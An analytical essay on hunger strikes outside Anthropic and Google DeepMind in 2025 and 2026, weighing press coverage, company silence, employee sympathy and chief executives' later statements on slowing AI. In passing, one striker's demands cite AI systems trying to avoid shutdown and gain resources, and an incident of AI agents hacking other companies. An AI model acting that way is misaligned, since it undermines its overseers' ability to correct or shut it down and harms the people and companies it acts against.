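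The prisoners' coverage can be compared only roughly with that of the AI strikers. Trazzi and Sheremet may seem to have done well, with an article in the Telegraph and an item on Sky News within about two weeks, but they could go home whenever they liked. The prisoners were awaiting trial in state custody, and one went to hospital on his 29th day without food. Editors might reasonably treat the two cases differently, and reporting on people awaiting trial carries legal risks. Nobody has published a matching archive count for the AI strikes, and the 12 "mentions" of the prisoners may include articles that were mainly about something else. Still, the count shows that going without food for weeks does not guarantee coverage in Britain.

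Cammaerts attributed the low number to a deliberate editorial choice, but a count of articles cannot establish that. His historical comparison is more useful because it shows that hunger strikes can get heavy coverage without much sympathy. British newspapers covered the suffragettes' hunger strikes before the First World War extensively, with what one historian called a "mixture of fascination and hostility". In 1981 they wrote a great deal about the IRA hunger strikers but showed them little compassion.

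### The argument over publicity

People who shared the strikers' fears disagreed about whether publicity would help. Mikhail Samin, the critic whom Trazzi answered online, admired the strikers' courage but wished they had not started. He argued that a hunger strike works when the target must either give in or look like a villain, and when the strikers have a good strategy and plenty of supporters. In his view, a few outsiders asking a company to give up its main work did not meet that standard. He also doubted that American media would pay much attention. Even if they did, he thought the strikes might make the cause look more marginal, because refusing food shows people that a man is frightened without giving them a reason to think he is right.

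A commenter on another forum was harsher, arguing that a hunger strike can either attract public attention or force someone to act. The commenter thought these strikes could not force anyone to act and were very unlikely to attract public attention, because AI safety was not close to becoming a major public concern. The commenter expected them to impress only people who already agreed, some of whom might copy the strikers and damage their own health.

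Trazzi replied during his fast that most of Samin's criticism applied to Reichstadter. He said DeepMind could reasonably grant his own request to Hassabis. On attention, he said that Business Insider had already published two pieces and that he had given three more interviews in the previous 24 hours. He offered to discuss the strike's effects again at the end of the year. Samin said he would change his mind somewhat if a story with a good message went viral in the United States.

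The evidence on attention supports Trazzi, since the strikes reached general readers in two countries, well beyond the people who already worried about AI. The prediction that others would copy the tactic also came true, though Trazzi would count that as a success. His fast followed Reichstadter's, Sheremet joined him, and Pho (2026) reported in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that the tactic returned to Anthropic's door in November 2026.

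The coverage probably did not meet Samin's stricter test. Business Insider's story spread, but some versions had "WTF?!" or "Literally Starving Themselves" at the top and were unclear about what the men were asking for. Readers' comments under midian182's article were mostly jokes. One reader wanted to join in to lose weight, another wondered who was paying for the protest, and another said the strikers would stop being a nuisance if they kept it up.

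A few comments were more thoughtful. One reader was dismissive of the language about extinction but said the damage done by social media made the wider worry reasonable. Another asked whether the other companies would stop even if Anthropic did, a question missing from the early interviews with Reichstadter. A dozen or so comments on a technology site are a very poor sample of public opinion, but they suggest how people can hear about a hunger strike without taking its message seriously.

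Trazzi answered Samin more fully in his documentary, which he released on 8 January 2026. He later said the film had cost about $13,500 in contractors' fees, and reported 87,000 views and 2,600 hours of watch time. The average view therefore lasted about 1 minute 50 seconds, or 8 percent of the film's 22 minutes. Many viewers probably left within seconds, while a much smaller group stayed. If all the watch time had come from people who finished the film, about 7,000 would have seen it in full, a respectable audience for a film about a small protest but far smaller than the view count suggests.

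Trazzi considered the main result to be Hassabis's remark at Davos, about two weeks later, in favour of a pause if every company joined. He assumed that people inside DeepMind had watched the film and that this had put pressure on Hassabis or led the journalist to ask the question. The timing fits, and the question was very close to what Trazzi had asked for outside DeepMind.

The evidence for a causal link is still weak. Nothing in the exchange shows that Hassabis or the journalist, Emily Chang, had the film in mind. Hassabis also presented the idea as an old one. According to *Hassabis on the future of AI*, he said he was already on record about what he would like to see, and that "it was always my dream" for companies to collaborate scientifically as AGI came close. If so, the film may have helped prompt the question, but it probably did not change his mind.

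There is also some tension between demands a chief executive can accept and demands that will draw a crowd. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that protests built on "hedged demands", such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does, "can only rally so many people". Anger at unaccountable billionaires has a wider appeal. Press coverage of Trazzi's demand supports this. His condition made the request reasonable, but it was the first thing writers cut when they needed a short summary.

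### Later stories about violence

By 2026 the strikes had become background to more alarming news about Stop AI. Morgan's February article in UnHerd opens with Reichstadter looking "almost frail" outside Anthropic, with a folding chair and a chalkboard. It then moves to Sam Kirchner, who took no part in the hunger strikes. Kirchner allegedly assaulted Stop AI's new leader, Matthew Hall, after Hall refused him access to the group's funds. Hall said Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". After Kirchner disappeared, a member of the group warned the police that he might be a danger to people at AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its offices.

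Morgan carefully separated Reichstadter's conduct from Kirchner's. The article reports that Stop AI reaffirmed its commitment to non-violence and that its members knew of no specific threat. It also describes a vigil at which they prayed for the lives of people who work at AI companies. A Techdirt article on Stop AI and its missing co-founder separated the two men less clearly. It introduced them together as the group's two central organisers, called Kirchner "the current fugitive", and listed the hunger strike among Reichstadter's protests.

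Goldman's April 2026 article in Fortune, written days after the attempted firebombing of Altman's home, mentioned the hunger strike only in a clause of a sentence about Reichstadter's and Kirchner's protests at OpenAI. The next sentence reported that police had booked Reichstadter into jail in December for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. Both Pause AI and Stop AI condemned the attempted firebombing and said the suspect had never been a member.

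Readers had good reason to want to know about these groups after an attempted firebombing, and Reichstadter's arrests were part of that history. But the hunger strikes were non-violent and risked only the strikers' own health. Reichstadter had probably left Stop AI before he began his fast, and Trazzi and Sheremet were protesting on another continent with a different demand.

During the London fast, one online critic worried that the strikes would make all AI protest look more like Stop AI. Reichstadter's strike did come to be seen roughly that way, though probably much more because of the alleged assault and the firebombing than because of the fast itself. Goldman's sentence included the strike in a list of confrontations and didn't mention what Reichstadter had asked Anthropic to do.

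## What Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their staff said

DeepMind issued one short statement in response to the strikes, and Anthropic appears never to have commented publicly on Reichstadter's fast. Employees' remarks are more revealing, but nearly all of those about the strikes come from the strikers' own accounts.

### The official responses

Business Insider reported on about 7 September that neither company had immediately responded to its request for comment. That means little, because 7 September was a Sunday and few press officers would have been at work. But Anthropic had also given no comment to The Verge when it published about ten days later, or to Decrypt when it published later still. Anthropic's silence to three outlets over several weeks, while a man was on hunger strike outside its entrance, looks much more like a decision than an accident.

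Amanda Carl Pratt, DeepMind's communications director, sent The Verge a statement saying that people would hold differing views about AI, that the technology could bring great benefits, and that safety was a priority for the company. She did not mention the strikers, their letter or the conditional pause.

Pratt's remark about differing views also misses the point of the dispute. Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement, so he and Trazzi already agreed that the risk of extinction was worth taking seriously. Trazzi wanted to know whether DeepMind would stop if its rivals agreed to stop too, and a company that puts safety first could answer yes or no. A communications director cannot commit a company to halting its main research, and Pratt did not reject the idea, but her statement left DeepMind's position on a conditional pause unknown.

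Google declined to say why Hassabis had not replied to the strikers. This is more significant than an unanswered email because someone at Google received the question and chose not to answer.

Five months later Morgan wrote that the strikes had earned coverage in The Verge and elsewhere "even if Anthropic and DeepMind themselves did not respond". That seems right about Anthropic but is wrong about DeepMind, because Pratt had given The Verge her statement. Morgan may have meant that neither company responded to the demands, which would be accurate.

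### Why Anthropic may have stayed silent

A company has good reasons not to bargain with someone who is damaging his own health. If Amodei had agreed to a meeting on the twentieth day, the next protester would have learned that fasting for 20 days can get you a meeting with a chief executive. Someone made a similar argument to Trazzi before his fast, saying that DeepMind should ignore him whether or not he was willing to die. A friendly reply might also have encouraged Reichstadter to continue, and if he had then collapsed, Anthropic would have had to defend what it wrote.

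Nor was Amodei avoiding the subject of risk. He gave his 25 percent estimate to an audience in Washington while Reichstadter was still fasting.

In 2025 Amodei said AI companies had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He was talking about job losses, but Business Insider reprinted the remark in its story on the strikes. Reichstadter was asking for roughly this kind of honesty in his fallback demand, which was for an explanation from Amodei. An estimate of the danger does not meet that demand.

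The worry about rewarding hunger strikes applies mainly to the meeting. Anthropic could have published an explanation without naming Reichstadter or promising him anything. So its refusal to negotiate is fairly easy to defend, more so than its failure to answer the question.

Trazzi had expected more from Anthropic. Before his own fast, he listed reasons for protesting there rather than at OpenAI. He thought many Anthropic employees cared about safety and might pressure their managers, and that Amodei would look inconsistent if the company treated a striker badly. He also thought Reichstadter was much more likely to get a meeting with Anthropic's leaders than with OpenAI's, but Reichstadter apparently never got one. It is somewhat unfair to Anthropic that its reputation for caring about safety helped make it a target.

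The companies may also have had a more selfish reason for silence. During the London fast, one commenter said that if any chief executive answered the strikers, the others would look worse for staying silent. Samin doubted that a reply from Hassabis would make Amodei look like much of a villain, but accepted that it might lead a journalist to ask Amodei the same question. Amodei could then no longer plausibly claim not to have noticed.

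### What employees told the strikers

Pratt seems to be the only employee of either company whom reporters quoted by name about the strikes in September 2025. Other employees' remarks came through the strikers. Reichstadter said that Anthropic workers tended to look away as they passed him, though one admitted sharing his fear. The London strikers described a DeepMind employee who thought AI was more likely than not to cause human extinction, but who stayed because DeepMind was among the most safety-conscious companies.

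The DeepMind employee's reasoning is understandable. Someone who expects the race to continue regardless may think it better for careful people to take part, and may believe that a less worried person would take the job if they left. The companies usually make the same argument against a unilateral halt. An employee who believed it could still have supported Trazzi's demand without resigning.

Such remarks are hard to weigh because nobody outside the conversations can check the wording, or whether the speaker was a senior researcher or a new recruit in another department. Sympathetic employees were also more likely to stop and talk, and people tend to be kind to someone who has not eaten for a week. DeepMind employs thousands of people, so one employee's fear doesn't show what the staff as a whole believed.

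Still, the strikers probably did not invent the DeepMind remark. It includes a compliment to the company they were protesting against, and an invented remark would more likely have included a promise to quit. Employees also had a reason not to give their names, since they could have been fired for commenting publicly on a protest against their employer.

Trazzi made a broader claim in January 2026. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, a post announcing his documentary, he wrote that the protest had "received internal support from employees at DeepMind". The post gives no names, numbers or details of the support, which could have been anything from an organised effort to persuade managers to a few kind words to the protesters outside.

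His remarks during the fast suggest something closer to the second. He told Samin that he had received support from people in the street, including employees of Google, DeepMind, Meta and Sony. According to one commenter, Trazzi had also posted on X about conversations with two sympathetic DeepMind employees and with David Silver, one of the lab's best-known researchers, who was "vaguely sympathetic". This is a commenter's summary of Trazzi's impression, so it is very weak evidence of what Silver thought.

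Even if all these reports are accurate, staff sympathy may have changed nothing. Samin said that some people at DeepMind were already more pessimistic than Yudkowsky. He expected them to sympathise with the strikers but questioned whether they would do anything differently. He allowed that the strike might give them a reason to raise the subject with colleagues, but there is no public evidence that this happened.

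### What employees said under their own names

In 2026 several employees of the two companies spoke publicly about the dangers of AI, though apparently not about the strikes. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned early in the year and told colleagues in an open letter that "the world is in peril". In the letter, which Morgan quoted, Sharma blamed a series of connected crises, including AI.

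In July, staff from several rival AI companies signed a joint statement about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. "They don't want a pause," Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune. The statement is much better evidence of staff opinion than the strikers' anecdotes, because people signed an agreed text. The signatories also asked for much less than Reichstadter, who wanted Anthropic to stop at once.

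Jacob Coxon, who had left OpenAI to join Anthropic, came closer to Reichstadter's view. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that he quit the industry in September 2026, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Reichstadter had hoped to find a few people inside Anthropic who would act on their fears, and Coxon seems to be one. But he left a year after the fast, and the report doesn't link his departure to it.

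### Later positions on a pause

Hassabis refused to sign the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and has since said that only the signatories would have stopped and nobody would have monitored them. He also argued that a pause could make things worse, because chips would keep improving during a ten-year moratorium, and by its end a lone programmer at home might have the computing power of a data centre.

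Trazzi's condition addresses the worry that only some companies would stop, but not the question of monitoring. Hassabis's point about chips is more serious because it applies even if everyone takes part. A pause would also need to cover chips, or end before hardware advanced too far. Hassabis could have given Trazzi this reasonable answer in September 2025.

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis was more favourable to a pause, but he set a harder condition than Trazzi, who needed agreement only from the major AI companies. Hassabis said "I think so" to a pause that all the big companies joined, then added that stopping would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. He seemed to want governments to agree too, and he suggested that the last steps to AGI should take place in an international body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. *Hassabis on the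 future of AI* quotes his remarks at length.

The newsletter writer Robert Wright thought Hassabis's January statement was "a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expected the other companies to agree soon. That is a fair reason not to give Hassabis much credit. But if Wright is right, Hassabis could have said it just as easily in September, when two men were on hunger strike outside his office to hear something similar.

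Amodei also spoke at Davos. In a World Economic Forum podcast, he described both AI's promise of curing cancer and its "immense and grave risks". When Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good, Amodei replied that he would prefer it and that it would be "better for the world". But he thought it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slowed down, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. He did not dispute that slowing down would be good, which had been a large part of Reichstadter's case.

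He went further on 12 September 2026 in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had tried to build AI carefully while succeeding commercially, but that this was no longer enough. He argued that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk and Altman agreed within hours. That evening, Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", but that the details needed working through.

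This was a major change in what the leaders were willing to say, but they had not accepted either of the strikers' demands. Amodei wanted slower progress, which he expected would "still seem fast". He thought American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China allowed, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. Trazzi had asked DeepMind to stop if its rivals stopped, but the slowdown Amodei proposed would last only while one group of rivals stayed behind.

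By then Hassabis was also in a weaker position to make the promise than he had been as chief executive in September 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in August that he was giving up that title to become DeepMind's chairman, and that staff in London wondered whether he would keep any real influence over the lab's direction.

Critics doubted the leaders' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official who thought that slowing down would help America's adversaries, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture",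 meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour. His challenge was similar to Reichstadter's demand that Anthropic act first, although he did not share Reichstadter's reasons.

The strikes probably had little to do with the September announcements. Amodei said he had changed his mind "over the last few months", and one of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer. Berkowitz named other pressures, including unpopular data centres, public fear of catastrophe and politicians looking for votes before the midterm elections. Coxon had resigned only days earlier. The strikes may have helped a little to make fears of catastrophe respectable, but these other explanations are much stronger.

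Amodei's essays contain something like the explanation Reichstadter had asked for. In September he argued that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected the idea that building AI was like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He wrote that the risk depended on how companies built AI and how societies governed it, so it was important to ask how to build it as well as whether to.

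That is a serious reply, but it doesn't quite address Reichstadter's complaint that companies were imposing risk on people who never agreed to it. If careful companies can reduce the risk, careful people have a reason to build AI, but not necessarily the right to impose the remaining risk on others. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserted, more than argued, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs. Amodei's essay also proposed legislation, including outside evaluators working inside AI companies and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself.

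### Elliot Callender's hunger strike in November 2026

Around 23 November 2026, Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic in San Francisco. He wanted the company to stop work on recursive self-improvement, in which each version of an AI becomes better at making the next. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told investors that month that its technology had passed a threshold requiring precautions against recursive self-improvement.

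Callender listed eight conditions and said that any one of them would end his fast, as TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reported. Two were within Anthropic's power:

- The company could put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. It would have to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all try to gain resources or avoid being shut down, and mention an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked other companies.
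- It could halt all its AI research, development and training, and spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.

Governments could also end the fast by ratifying a treaty to halt AI development or, in California or Washington, by using executive powers to stop recursive self-improvement. Callender's other four conditions were finding a better use for his time, a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, a collapse of civil infrastructure lasting more than 72 hours, and his health falling below limits he had set.

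Callender's request for a warning was much smaller than Reichstadter's request for a shutdown. Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus that AI could be catastrophic, so Callender was partly asking it to give customers the same warning. But lawyers expect a prospectus to describe the worst possibilities, and few companies would put those words on everything they sell. Giving Reichstadter an hour with Amodei would have been much easier for Anthropic.

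Anthropic did not immediately respond to Davis's request for comment. Davis's article appeared on the day after Thanksgiving, when many American offices are closed, so the lack of an immediate reply is weak evidence of a refusal. Callender was still there on 2 December, his tenth day, when Pho wrote about him.

By then the lockdown at OpenAI and the attempted firebombing of Altman's home had given Anthropic a reason for caution that it had lacked in September 2025. Nothing suggests that Callender was dangerous, but a company might understandably tell its staff to keep away from protesters. He was also open about the leverage he hoped to gain. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quoted him as saying it would be "bad press for Anthropic if I had to go 40+ days". Anthropic would have had to weigh that pressure before answering him.

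Callender reportedly spoke to several sympathetic Anthropic employees. This comes from a Ukrainian article, InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), which took its information from other websites and misreported his warning about bad press as a polite wish to spare the company from it. Its account of the employees' sympathy could easily contain a similar mistake, though it resembles what Reichstadter and Trazzi said about the staff they met.
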